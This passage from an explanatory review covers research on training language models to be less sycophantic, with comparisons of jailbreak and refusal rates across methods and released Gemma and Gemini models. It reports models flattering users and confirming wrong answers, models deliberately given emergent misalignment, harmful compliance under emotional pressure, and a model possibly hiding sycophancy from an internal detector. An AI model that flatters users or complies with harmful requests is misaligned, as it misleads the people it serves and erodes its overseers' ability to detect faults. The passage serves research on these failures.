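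The same idea can be applied with DPO, by training the model to prefer the clean reply to the wrapped one. This gave the best result of any method on the smallest model. On Gemini, however, it nearly doubled the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer, from 14% to 27%, so a method that works on a small open model may fail on a larger one.

### When a model is already a flatterer

Consistency training also depends on the clean answers being good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of several faults, then applied seven consistency methods. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on arithmetic examples in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

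On these models, BCT raised sycophancy by 10 points on average and ACT by 18.8. The models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so training for consistency reinforced the sycophancy. The effect of training a model on its own selected or revised answers depended heavily on its earlier training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama and barely changed in the versions with ordinary post-training.

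BCT and ACT had the opposite effect on models with emergent misalignment, reducing harmful behaviour by about 17 points. Losing malice did not make any of these models a flatterer. Malice fell in one set of models and flattery rose in a separate set with a different fault, so the results only slightly resemble the trade-off in the hypothesis. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably, and the sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

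Across all the faults, the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it went up in 489 of 494 runs. So the training that made sycophantic models flatter more also tended to make models comply more with harmful requests, though from a very low starting point.

### Agreement as a reason

A reply can agree with the user because the user is right or because agreeing pleases them. The text may be the same in both cases, so a reward based only on the text can't distinguish them. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to penalise the reason for agreeing instead. Their approach lets a model detect that a reply agrees with the user but aims to stop it from preferring the reply for that reason.

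They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of ν²

For sycophancy, the ordinary loss is the DPO loss. The quantity ν measures how much the model's preference between two replies depends on a direction in its activations that tracks sycophancy. If removing that direction would not change the preference, ν is zero and there is no penalty, no matter how much the preferred reply agrees with the user.

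The team tested this on preference data that, taken as a whole, made models sycophantic, although no single example caused the problem. Changing only the data or the loss on individual answers did not fix it. The penalty, which left the preference data unchanged, reduced sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities.

A model trained against an internal direction may learn to represent sycophancy in another way that the original detector misses. In these experiments, Fel and colleagues could still detect sycophancy after refitting their detector to the trained model. In a separate experiment, they used a related penalty to make models less harmful.

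### What happens to harmlessness

Few studies measure everything a developer would want to know before using one of these methods. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a dash means the main experiments did not measure the outcome.

| Method and model | Sycophancy | Accepting true corrections | Harmful requests | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for standing firm, Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | – | – |
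| DPO for standing firm and updating, same model and test | −26.4 | +0.9 | – | – |
| Five-part reward, Llama 3.1 8B | −16.5 | – | – | Less validation and indirectness |
| BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.2 | – | Jailbreaks −64.9, in a separate copy | A few examples |
| Feature injection, Qwen3.5 35B | −53.5 | – | Refusals +1.7 | – |

The sycophancy figures come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. Only the last row, from *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, gives results on both sycophancy and harmful requests for the same trained model. That study found no consistent link between sycophancy and refusals.

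The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones, steering each model along a sycophancy-related direction during training. The steering supplies some of the sycophancy in the examples, so the weights have less of it to learn. When the researchers stopped steering after training, the model flattered less than one trained on the same examples without steering.

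In the 35-billion-parameter model, this lowered sycophancy by 53.5 points and raised refusals of plainly harmful requests by 1.7 points. In the 2-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1. The smaller model's drop in refusals is the kind of effect the hypothesis predicts, but reversing the direction, which made all three models more sycophantic, did not consistently make them refuse more.

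The results differed when the user put pressure on the model. The researchers repeated the 296 harmful requests with an added line of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment that urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers cut the refusal rate for these requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 percentage points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Selected models trained with the added direction had refusal rates 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points higher than those trained without it. In the largest model, this reversed about 95% of the drop in refusals.

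This is better evidence than Su and colleagues' finding that sycophantic models were easier to misuse, because here both versions of a model learned from the same examples. It suggests that a flattering model is less safe when a user adds emotional pressure to a harmful request, and that reducing the flattery can make it safer.

The researchers found the direction by comparing sycophantic and independent answers in seven kinds of situation, one of which was harmful requests, so it may represent some willingness to help with such requests as well as flattery. They also taught base models to flatter, then limited how much the models learned. But a developer with a finished assistant has to remove existing flattery without undoing the assistant's safety training.

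### Comparing released models

If developers had to accept more sycophancy to get more harmlessness, the trade-off might be visible in the models they release. The untreated models in the Google DeepMind study allow a small comparison because the team gave all five the same tests.

Google's Gemma 3 27B was slightly more sycophantic and easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B. It chose the user's wrong answer 32.2% of the time, up from 29.6%. Its jailbreak rate rose from 71.3% to 76.4% on ClearHarm and from 44.4% to 55.5% on a second test. It also answered 93% of the harmless requests on a test of over-refusal, compared with 74.4% for the older model. The newer model seems to have been more willing both to agree with users and to comply with their requests, whether harmful or harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy and on both jailbreak tests.

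Comparing model sizes within Gemma 2 shows the opposite pattern. The 27-billion-parameter model was much less sycophantic than the 2-billion-parameter one, but easier to jailbreak. Greater capability could explain both results without any difference in character. A larger model can answer more questions correctly, which helps it resist a wrong suggestion, and it may also be better at following the elaborate role-play in a jailbreak.
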